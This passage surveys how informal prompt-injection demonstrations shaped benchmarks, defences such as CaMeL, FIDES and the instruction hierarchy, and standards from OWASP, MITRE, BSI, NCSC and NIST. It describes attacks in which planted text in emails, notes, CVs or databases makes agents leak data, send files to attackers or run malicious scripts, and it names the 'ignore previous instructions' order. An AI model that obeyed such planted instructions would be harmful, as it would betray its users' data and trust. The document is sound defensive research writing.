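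Both benchmarks draw on informal demonstrations, in different ways. Zhan and colleagues cite six sources for their statement that people had documented real indirect injections against OpenAI's plugins. Three are posts by Rehberger, and the others are by Greshake, Samoilenko and Piltch. All six are blog posts or news articles, so the only evidence they give that anyone had attacked real plugins is informal.

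Zhan and colleagues built their test cases from 330 simulated tools that other researchers had already described, not from the demonstration posts. The demonstrations helped to justify the benchmark but contributed little to its contents. The exception was the order to disregard earlier instructions. Zhan and colleagues cite Selvi's and NVIDIA's posts, alongside Perez and Ribeiro's paper, to show that this order was effective.

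Debenedetti and colleagues cite Goodside's September 2022 tweet for the definition of prompt injection and include its attack among the four they compare in their experiment. Their own attack message was clearly more effective than Goodside's. They also cite four of Willison's posts, including the one that named prompt injection. This is a noticeable change from 2023, when Greshake and colleagues cited neither man, though two benchmarks can't show what the whole field was doing.

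Goodside's tweet had shown that a particular phrase could work. Debenedetti and colleagues found that a different phrase worked much better on a later model, and that choosing the best of the four phrases they compared for each task raised the success rate by about another 10%. A developer who tested only Goodside's phrase would therefore have underestimated the danger.

### Automated attacks and the complaint about gradients

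People wrote all of these attacks by hand. Researchers also developed programs that search for attacks automatically, and some studied the manual attacks first. In *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) review manual attacks partly to understand how they influenced more advanced ones.

The best-known automated method, from Zou and colleagues in 2023, adds a string of apparently meaningless words and symbols to a forbidden request. A program picks which parts of the string to change by using the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. It tries several replacements, keeps the best one and repeats until the model complies.

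Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals. An attacker without that access has to use a substitute model and hope the result carries over to the target. Zou and colleagues' strings worked on several models, including ChatGPT, but someone who wants to hijack an email assistant can write a sentence in plain English instead.

Researchers had been arguing about this since before ChatGPT. Machine learning experts had spent years using gradients to fool systems such as image classifiers and malware detectors. In the 2022 position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry complained of a gap between this research and practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's group could not identify a single attacker who had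 computed gradients for a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that defences against such attacks tend to be expensive, so a company that prepares for the wrong threat wastes money.

In a small example of the same gap, Inie and colleagues describe a professional red team that dropped an academic method for attacking models in favour of what people were doing on Twitter.

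*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that a real attacker may not compute gradients, but argues that one could run much the same search by making random changes, testing each one and keeping the best. If so, a gradient attack is a quick way to estimate what a patient attacker might eventually find. This argument is more convincing when the attacker can make many attempts and see the results, but someone who sends a hostile email to a stranger's assistant often can't do either.

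The strongest case for automating attacks is that defences can easily pass handwritten tests. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that a developer can readily build a defence that stops any specific attack but fails against a slightly different one. A program that keeps adapting its text tests such a defence better than a well-known phrase does. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) applies automated attacks to AgentDojo for this kind of evaluation.

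Apruzzese's complaint mostly does not apply to the informal demonstrations, since they used ordinary language against products that people could buy, but a related one does. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had called "real-world", many of them from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. In some cases academics had attacked a live system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to do so or what they would gain. Similarly, a blogger who steals his own test data from Copilot shows that a criminal could use the method, but not that any criminal would choose it over an ordinary phishing email.

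## From blog proposals to tested defences

Simon Willison proposed two defences against prompt injection in the attack's first year, but published no tests of either. In September 2022 he asked for a language model with separate inputs for instructions and data, but nobody has yet built one that reliably keeps the two apart. In April 2023 he described an assistant made of two models, and by 2026 Google and Microsoft had both used that idea in software.

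Four days after making the first proposal, Willison asked for formal research proving that separate inputs could give "rock-solid protection". He thought ordinary testing could never prove this, because an attacker might always find a phrasing nobody had tried, and each new version of a model would have to be tested from scratch.

By April 2023 he doubted that current models could support the idea, and the design he published that month did not require a model to distinguish instructions from data.

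### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) began with strict rules. A model that reads untrusted text must not be able to take any action an attacker could abuse. If it might also see private data, it must not produce external links or images. These rules seemed to exclude most of what people want from an assistant, so he divided the work among three components.

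- The privileged model receives the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The designer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment.
- The controller is ordinary software. It runs the tools, stores the results and passes references to them between the models.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email.

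1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email and names the result $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

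If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only write text. The privileged model could forward the documents but never receives the instruction. Willison allowed one exception to this separation. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

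Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes all the protection. Users could still paste hostile text into their own requests, and an attacker who hijacked a summary could use it to trick them into copying private data onto the attacker's website.

### What CaMeL kept and what it added

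In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, Debenedetti and colleagues credited Willison with the Dual LLM pattern and pointed out a flaw in it. Willison wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the flaw was new to him.

In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps without reading the notes, so an attacker who has tampered with the notes can't add a step. But the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from them, and the attacker can make it return a different one, so the assistant follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

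In security engineering, "control flow" means the choice and order of actions, and "data flow" means the values passed between them. The Dual LLM pattern protects the control flow but leaves the data flow open to tampering.

The paper's system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models and adds protection for the data. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and gives every value a capability, a tag that records its source and who is allowed to read it. Bob's address came from the notes, so its tag marks it as untrusted, and anything the program computes from it is untrusted too.

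Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. A policy for sending email might allow any recipient the user already trusts and require the user's approval for others. In the example, the interpreter would prompt the user to approve the attacker's address, and the user could notice that it wasn't Bob's.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) write in *CaMeLoT* that this way of tracking data comes from computer security research of the 1970s and 1980s. The blog post therefore supplied the arrangement of the models, but the method of repairing it came from much older academic research.

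CaMeL's developers concluded that it had not solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write its security policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are too strict, users get so many approval requests that they start agreeing to everything. Willison had predicted this in 2023 for any assistant that relied on confirmation.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

The developers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Other researchers later found that it stops nearly all the attacks but fails at many ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) compares CaMeL with an undefended agent, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports its results on all of AgentDojo's tests, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines the effect of its policies.

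| Test | Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kairos* | No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| *Kairos* | CaMeL | Fewer than with no defence | Under half |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | CaMeL with policies on | Not directly comparable | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |

All three papers present rival defences, so their developers had an interest in CaMeL doing badly. The SecureClaw team also had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run it on the benchmark, which may have caused some failures. But all three teams, working separately, found that it completed fewer than half the tasks, so the loss in task completion is probably real, at least for the configurations they tried.

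Much of the drop in completed tasks seems to come from the policies. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 7 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. TypeGuard, a different system with similarly strict rules, went from 15 completed tasks to 8 when its developers turned the rules on. Strict policies block many useful tasks because they forbid an assistant from acting on something it has just read, such as an address in a message.

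The rival systems let a few attacks succeed in order to complete more tasks. Kairos let 2.7% of attacks through and completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as the undefended agent. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, it completed 37.1% under attack, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent.

CaMeL's guarantee also applies to only one agent at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) connected three CaMeL agents: one that queried a database of job applicants, one that sent messages, and one that coordinated the other two. The user asked the agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

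The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as untrusted. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent planned an extra step and emailed the data to the attacker. Willison had warned about this kind of mistake in 2023, where untrusted text reaches a privileged model through a connection between components.

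Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap between agents by sending instructions and untrusted data between them through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Only an attack designed for the gap showed that it mattered, because the benchmark alone would have made it look trivial. The researchers ran CaMeL without policies, so these results concern only attacks on the control flow. The fix reduced the number of tasks completed, but by less with stronger models.

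Other researchers have extended the design. Nikolaou and colleagues check the plan before it runs, so that a security team's agent doesn't work on an alert for an hour and then get blocked because it lacks approval to disconnect a computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two models to agents that operate a screen. The planner writes a program with branches for what the agent might find, and a quarantined vision model answers questions about the screenshots.

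### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) included the Dual LLM pattern as one of six in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that general-purpose agents can be made reliably safe with current models, so they ask what useful agents people can build by giving up some generality. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

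| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get a different listed action chosen, if the hostile text is in the user's request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Change the contents of an email the user asked for |
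| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | Get one document misclassified, for example as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by reference | Change a value, such as Bob's address |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change the contents of a message, unless a policy prevents it |
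| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

The patterns suit different jobs. A customer service bot that only has to send people to the right settings page can use the action-selector pattern and lose very little. The paper works through ten cases, including a booking assistant, a tool for screening CVs and a software engineering agent.

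Informal work contributed to the set of patterns in at least two places. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit Willison with the Dual LLM pattern and describe map-reduce as a special case of it. They introduce context-minimisation partly to defend against hostile text that users paste in from a website, and cite Samoilenko's post on ChatGPT for that attack. These credits are specific, but they are not fully independent of CaMeL's, because Debenedetti worked on both papers.

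### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI tried to change the model itself. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over any from a web page or tool. This resembles Willison's proposal for separate inputs, but the model only learns to respect the separation, and nothing enforces it.

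A model should still follow lower-level instructions that are compatible with higher-level ones. A car sales bot, for example, should speak Spanish if a user asks. The researchers therefore made two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. To produce realistic attacks, they rewarded a second model when instructions it planted in search results confused the first.

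The new model was up to 63% more robust on the main tests than a similar model without this training, and up to 34% more robust against types of attack left out of the training, including jailbreaks. It also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Willison (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, called the paper by far the most detailed on prompt injection he had seen from OpenAI.

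The paper cites Willison's 2022 post, another of his on attacks hidden in images, and the work by Greshake and colleagues. Its tests also used informal material, including prompts from the Jailbreak Chat website and attacks written by Tensor Trust players. The posts and games therefore helped determine what OpenAI measured, though the citations don't show that they gave OpenAI the idea of a hierarchy. The paper explains that idea by comparing it to operating systems, which have long given some programs more authority than others.

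Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain "vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks", and later results support this. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* reported that GPT-5 Mini scored only 0.76 out of 1 on a Tensor Trust test in which a user tries to override a developer. New training raised the score to 0.91. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) found in *IH-Challenge* that average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

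The new training used simple tasks that a short program could grade, partly because a model acting as judge can make mistakes. The trained model did very well on OpenAI's internal test of attacks on agents, but the attacks in that test do not adapt to the defence. People also liked the model's ordinary answers slightly less, with its preference score falling from 0.46 to 0.40.

Trained defences have generally done worse on newer tests. *AgentDyn* (2026) evaluated Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. Attacks against it succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo but 9.0% on AgentDyn's benchmark, which has more open-ended tasks. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) also highlighted *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study that tried newer attacks on published defences.

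Better training makes a model fall for fewer attacks, but an attacker who does fool it can use every tool it has. CaMeL's system is designed on the assumption that the quarantined model will be fooled. It limits the damage an attacker can then do, but these limits also prevent it from doing some tasks.

### A claim of influence from 2022

*Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen, 2025) describes experiments from 2022 that resembled OpenAI's later work. The researchers put tags around the user's text and trained three small GPT-3 models not to follow instructions inside the tags. For example, if the task was to correct grammar and the text contained an order to print an insult, the model was supposed to correct the grammar of the order.

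Before this training, attempts to redirect the models succeeded 26%, 31% and 18% of the time, and afterwards none succeeded. The researchers could not afford to train the largest GPT-3 model, and they acknowledge that such training works poorly against new kinds of attack. Some of their summary is also unreliable. They write that the largest model appeared four times as vulnerable as the smallest, but their tables show success rates of 24% and 26% for the same type of attack.

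The preprint says these techniques "have since influenced" OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, and two academic defences, StruQ and SecAlign. It offers no evidence for this, such as a citation, a credit or a conversation with anyone involved. OpenAI's 2024 paper on the instruction hierarchy, which appeared a year before the preprint, does not cite the experiments and discusses StruQ as the closest earlier work on training.

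The claim about Constitutional AI is even less plausible. The experiments relied on the tool that Perez and Ribeiro released in November 2022, and Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December. That method trains a model to criticise its own answers using written principles, which has little to do with putting tags around a user's text.

A public code repository could have spread the idea before 2025. The preprint links to one but gives neither its release date nor any users. Later researchers seem to trace the approach elsewhere. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls OpenAI's hierarchy "the first training-based response", which also overlooks StruQ. Sandoval and colleagues may well have had the idea early, but the evidence supports independent invention much better than influence.

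### What had reached products by 2026

The instruction hierarchy is the most widely adopted defence, because OpenAI trains its models to follow it and developers get it without changing their software. The current order of priority, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user and tool. Designs that restrict what the agent can do require more work, and vendors have only partly adopted them.

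Google's Chrome browser uses a modified version of the two-model design. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate model that checks each action the browser's agent proposes and can veto it. Parker, a member of Chrome's security team, writes that the design was "inspired partially by the dual-LLM pattern" and by CaMeL. This is direct evidence that the blog post that proposed the dual-LLM pattern influenced a product. Google Cloud describes the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

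Chrome's version offers a weaker guarantee than Willison's because the model that plans the actions reads web pages, which his privileged model never would. Only the critic is isolated from the page's text, and it receives a description of the proposed action instead. The critic is still a language model and can misjudge an action, especially one that looks relevant to the task. Chrome therefore adds other limits, such as asking the user before a payment and restricting the sites on which the agent can click or type.

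Microsoft's version is closer to Willison's original proposal. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced FIDES, an experimental feature for developers using its Agent Framework. By default, FIDES stores untrusted text under a reference and sends the text to a "quarantined" model with no tools. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* names the Dual LLM pattern as the one such agents support. The shared vocabulary and mechanism make a link to Willison's post very likely, but Microsoft's engineers may have taken the idea from a later paper rather than directly from him.

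FIDES also tracks who may read each piece of data. Suppose Alex's assistant reads one email that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see. A reply based on both could reveal either, so its permitted readers are the people on both lists:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The assistant then can't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. The rule catches honest mistakes as well as attacks, because it applies whether or not anyone planted an instruction.

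FIDES's protection depends on developers labelling their data. It treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so one missing label can create a vulnerability. Once untrusted text enters the main model's input, FIDES treats the rest of the session as untrusted unless the developer removes that text. Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental support for FIDES to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, but users have to turn it on, and it does not yet cover every tool the agent can call.

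## How standards bodies and governments used the demonstrations

In early 2023, developers who wanted advice on securing an LLM application had to piece it together from scattered blog posts and papers. Standards bodies and government agencies began collecting this material that year. Many of their documents list sources, so readers can check how much came from demonstrations and how much from papers. The documents covered here advise developers and agencies but aren't legally binding.

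### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes lists of the most serious security problems in software. Steve Wilson, chief product officer at Contrast Security, started OWASP's list for LLM applications. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson recalls finding some research papers and blogs, summarising the papers with ChatGPT, and asking it to draft a top ten in the style of OWASP's list for websites. He sent the draft to Jeff Williams, who had written the first website list in 2001, without telling him that ChatGPT had written most of it. Williams encouraged him to continue.

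OWASP approved the project in May 2023, and hundreds of people joined. To choose the ten entries in version 1.1, published that October, members brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 possible threats and voted in several rounds. Smaller teams then revised each entry and opened it to public comment (OWASP, 2023).

The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs ranked prompt injection first. John Sotiropoulos, a core member of the group behind the list, explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* that developers face it whichever model they use and however they use it. The ranking was therefore based on practitioners' judgment rather than a count of attacks.

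Some of those practitioners had published attacks themselves. The contributors include Johann Rehberger; Rich Harang, whose NVIDIA team had reported the LangChain flaws; and Leon Derczynski, who co-wrote the interview study of people who attacked language models. Christoph Endres, who wrote the Bing Chat paper with Kai Greshake, says in a set of slides that the prompt injection entry is based on their research and that Greshake was on the writing team. Version 1.1 does not name Greshake as a contributor, though he may have worked on an earlier draft.

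OWASP's references show that it relied on both posts and papers. In the draft of 1 July, OWASP (2023) listed nine references under prompt injection: five posts, three papers and one document from OpenAI. The October version kept all nine and added two posts and a paper, making seven posts and four papers. Rehberger wrote three of the posts and Greshake two. The other two, by Kudelski Security and the hacker community AI Village, are mainly about designing safer applications, so not all seven posts should be counted as demonstrations.

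Two other entries in version 1.1 rely even more on informal work. The entry on applications that trust a model's output too readily cites Roman Samoilenko's post on the image leak, two posts by Rehberger and a public record of a LangChain flaw, but no academic papers. The entry on giving a model too much power cites Simon Willison's post on the Dual LLM pattern, which he had published less than six months earlier.

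OWASP's attack scenarios also resemble earlier demonstrations. In one, a web page makes a chatbot leak a summary of the conversation through an image address. In another, a job applicant hides praise in a CV that a recruiter's AI assistant will read. OWASP does not say what inspired each scenario, but its references include Greshake's post on planting text in a CV, which very likely inspired the second.

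The list, a standard reference for developers, also helped to spread the mistake of treating direct injection and jailbreaking as the same attack. The July draft defined direct injection as an attacker influencing the model's input. By October the entry described direct injections as "also known as 'jailbreaking'". Willison publicly complained about the confusion five months later.

OWASP added evidence from incidents to its ranking in 2026. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project had collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 contained enough detail to classify. According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, the community's vote counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%.

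Prompt injection stayed first in OWASP's top ten because of the vote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the list on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low incident count to companies working hard to stop the attack, so that fewer successes reach a public database. This is plausible, and the databases do miss some flaws, since OpenAI generally assigns no CVE number to those on its own servers. But the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger, perhaps because they had seen so many striking demonstrations.

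### How a demonstration becomes a catalogue entry

OWASP (2026) links the risks it lists to other references, including ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI run by the American non-profit MITRE. ATLAS divides an attack into steps and records a tactic (the attacker's goal) and a technique (the method used) for each one.

MITRE (2023) announced in November that it had worked with Microsoft to add techniques for attacking LLMs, which were "grounded in case studies" from that year. One of the three cases it named was Rehberger's theft of a ChatGPT conversation through a plugin. MITRE itself connected the demonstration to the new techniques, which is strong evidence of influence.

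PromptRiskDB's *ChatGPT Conversation Exfiltration* reproduces the entry, which credits Rehberger's blog and has seven steps.

| What happens in the attack | ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|
| The attacker writes the malicious prompt and puts it on a website (two steps) | Resource development |
| ChatGPT fetches the page with the WebPilot plugin | Initial access |
| ChatGPT follows the planted instructions | Execution |
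| The chat window loads an image and sends the conversation to the attacker | Exfiltration |
| The prompt makes ChatGPT call the Expedia plugin | Privilege escalation |
| The user loses privacy and may face further attacks | Impact |

This format lets a security team compare an attack on a chatbot with one on a malware detector, for example, and see where a defence could interrupt it. But it can make a demonstration look more like a crime than it was. In PromptRiskDB's *Indirect Prompt Injection Threats*, which reproduces the entry for Greshake's attack on Bing Chat, the last step is that the attacker could use the victim's details for identity theft or fraud, which Greshake never did. The entry labels the case an "exercise", but lists the possible fraud in the same way as the steps he had demonstrated. The steps also don't show how often the attack worked.

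Another of the three cases involved MathGPT, a website that used GPT-3 to write and run code for maths problems. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) records that the attacker first studied typical prompt injections, then tried harmless versions on the site. Later prompts revealed MathGPT's API key for GPT-3 and made the application hang. The sample phrase in the record closely resembles one Riley Goodside tweeted in September 2022. Many people had repeated that phrase by 2023, so the attacker may never have seen the tweet, but the case is a rare official record of someone learning from published examples.

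Outsiders can submit cases, and MITRE decides which to accept. When the security company Trend Micro announced that MITRE had accepted one of its cases, it wrote that only 31 submissions had been accepted since 2020. A demonstration therefore needs someone willing to write it up in MITRE's format, which favours companies with staff to do so.

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a rating for the evidence behind each technique:

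- "Feasible" means that it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- "Realized" means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

On MITRE's scale, a blogger's attack on a product ranks above an academic experiment in a simulation. That is reasonable for a company deciding which attacks to prepare for, but the rating doesn't measure how often a technique succeeds. In July 2026 MITRE still rated indirect prompt injection "demonstrated", while it rated direct injection "realized".

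MITRE rated the extraction of a model's hidden instructions only "feasible", even though Microsoft had confirmed that the instructions leaked from its Sydney chatbot in February 2023 were genuine. The ratings may depend on which cases are in the catalogue. If so, a well-known demonstration that nobody submitted would not affect them.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm rather than attack methods. Its entry on the hijacked remoteli.io bot dates the incident to 15 September 2022 and names the bot's owner, Stephan de Vries, as the person allegedly harmed. The entry includes four reports: two news stories, Willison's post naming prompt injection, and the preprint from Preamble's researchers. The post and the preprint both appeared before the incident date, so they can explain the attack but not report it. The editors treated them as equally useful background. Most of Rehberger's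 attacks would fit less easily in such a database, since he stole only his own test data.

### Germany's warning

On 18 July 2023, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued a warning about indirect prompt injection, and it posted an English translation five days later. BSI said it issued the warning because people were increasingly presenting working attacks on the internet and companies were quickly building language models into their products.

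BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023) says that all its examples come from actual proofs of concept and that the agency had reproduced some of them. It does not name the people who made them, but several of the examples are easy to recognise.

| BSI's example | Demonstration it resembles |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a video's transcript | Rehberger's attack through VoxScript |
| A chatbot that asks for credit card details | Greshake's attacks on Bing Chat |
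| Chat history that leaks through an external image | Samoilenko's and Rehberger's image leaks |
| A plugin that summarises recent emails and extracts information | Rehberger's attack through Zapier |
| Private code repositories made public | Rehberger's attack through Chat with Code |
| An agent that escapes its container and takes over the computer | Positive Security's attack on Auto-GPT |

The last match is particularly close because BSI described the same result as the Auto-GPT escape, an attacker gaining full control of the machine outside the container. Auto-GPT's developers had fixed the escape on 28 June, less than three weeks before the warning, and few other agents were running in containers at the time.

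BSI's bibliography has only five items: the German original of the warning, an earlier BSI paper, the paper by Greshake and colleagues, a post by OpenAI, and OWASP's July draft. The demonstrations appear there only through the Greshake paper. OpenAI's post mentions a proof-of-concept attack without describing it, but the OWASP draft links to several of Rehberger's posts, so a reader could still find the demonstrations by following those links.

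Greshake's colleagues claim more of the credit. Endres says in his slides that the warning was based on their research. CISPA, the German research centre where some of the team worked, says that their February 2023 report led, "among other things", to BSI's earlier paper on language models. Both have an interest in saying so, but BSI cites the paper as the first academic discussion of the flaw, and the team had contacted the agency directly about the team's attacks on Bing. The claims are partly right, because the paper gave BSI the name and the general explanation, but many of the examples came from people outside the team.

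BSI advised companies to assess the risk before connecting a model to other systems, to give it as few plugins as possible and to have a person approve important actions. It also wrote that no known defence was reliable without significantly limiting what the model could do. Tests of CaMeL later showed a similar trade-off.

### Britain's links to Reddit and a company blog

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its own advice on 30 August 2023. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C wrote that research suggested a model could not inherently distinguish instructions from data. He did not link to that research, and the only paper he did link was about whether language models showed signs of general intelligence. He illustrated prompt injection with a Reddit thread about Bing and a blog post by the software company Honeycomb.

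David C's main example was a hypothetical bank assistant that can answer questions about an account and move money. An attacker sends the customer a payment request with instructions hidden in the reference field. When the customer asks whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads the request and transfers money to the attacker. As in the plugin attacks, the victim asks an innocent question and the model reads the attacker's text while answering it, though nothing in the post shows that David C had those attacks in mind.

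He advised organisations to design systems so that they could accept the worst thing the model had permission to do. He also suggested that testers might need methods closer to social engineering (manipulating people) than to ordinary software testing.

In a companion post quoted by Professional Security, the NCSC wrote, "Hundreds of examples of prompt injection attacks have been published." Most of the examples published that year were informal, so the agency evidently knew of such work.

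By December 2025, David C was citing a wider range of sources. His article rejecting the comparison with SQL injection links to *The Attacker Moves Second*, the paper on breaking published defences, as well as to posts by Willison and Preamble. The NCSC matched its recommendations to ETSI TS 104 223, a European technical standard on AI security that grew out of a voluntary British code of practice. The first recommendation is to make developers aware that prompt injection exists.

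### The public contest at DEF CON

The US government's first large public effort was a contest in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The White House had announced on 4 May that leading AI companies would let the public attack their models there. AI Village organised the event with two non-profits. More than 2,200 people spent 50-minute sessions trying to make chatbots from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give false or harmful answers, or reveal a hidden credit card number.

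The contest gave official backing to what people had been doing on Twitter and Reddit since 2022. The White House announced it a week before OpenAI began releasing plugins to the public, so the plugin attacks can't have inspired it. Jailbreaks and the Sydney leaks were already famous by then, but the timing alone doesn't show that they inspired it.

It also tested a different risk from the one Rehberger was demonstrating. Contestants typed prompts into chatbots that had no access to anyone's email or files, so they could perform direct injections and jailbreaks but not hijack another person's agent. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored a later public contest on agents in March and April 2025. People competed for money to make the agents break their rules, for example by getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

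### NIST's definitions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidance for the US government and industry. In January 2024 it published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that gives researchers and companies common names for attacks on AI but recommends no particular product or rule. Its discussion of indirect prompt injection draws heavily on the paper by Greshake and colleagues.

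NIST's *Generative AI Profile*, published that July, lists risks and suggests how organisations can manage them. Its wording shows the influence of the paper by Greshake and colleagues. NIST defines indirect prompt injection as attackers exploiting applications remotely, "without a direct interface", by placing prompts in "data likely to be retrieved". Both phrases appear in the paper's abstract. NIST adds that security researchers had already shown how such attacks could steal data or run malicious code on another computer.

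The profile is voluntary, like the risk management framework it accompanies, but companies can still put a shared definition into contracts and test plans. The paper suited this use better than a blog post about one plugin because its definition covered any application that retrieves outside text.

### The US tests of agent hijacking

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST and since renamed CAISI, published its own experiments on agent hijacking. Its staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks that had an 81% success rate in AgentDojo's simulated office. They wrote the attacks using a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so the attacks were not tailored to the tasks used to measure them. The attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel service and Slack channel, which suggests that an attacker would not need detailed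 knowledge of the victim's setup.

CAISI also spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding more serious attacks. It tried to get the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address, send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, and email everyone the user was meeting that day with a personal message and a link that the attacker could control. All three kinds of attack frequently succeeded. CAISI then released its improved version of AgentDojo.

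The rise in the average success rate from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25 also shows how much the five malicious tasks varied. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)²⁵

If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts would be almost 100%. The average reached only 80%, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time while others worked easily. Repeated attempts make the most difference for attacks that seldom succeed. An attack with a 5% chance on each attempt has about a 72% chance of working at least once in 25, but a developer who tested it once would probably conclude that the agent was safe.

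CAISI recommended reporting each task separately because an average gives sending a harmless email the same weight as stealing a user's files. CAISI worried most about the task of running a malicious script, because it succeeded often and could let an attacker do much more damage afterwards.

The government's dataset page, *agentdojo inspect*, cites the paper by Greshake and colleagues, the AgentDojo paper and two code repositories. Informal demonstrations reached the tests indirectly through AgentDojo, whose developers had used Goodside's tweet and Willison's posts.

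The download attack also resembles Rehberger's October 2024 attack on Claude Computer Use, and CAISI tested the version of Claude released that month. But CAISI does not cite him, and its staff could easily have chosen the attack without seeing his post, because running an attacker's program is a standard goal in computer security.

CAISI went on to use hijacking tests to compare models from different countries. In a follow-up post a year later, it wrote that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek remained more vulnerable than leading American ones. On 8 January 2026, CAISI (2026) asked companies and researchers for information on how to measure and improve the security of agents, naming hijacking as one of the risks. The request did not restrict companies from building or selling agents.

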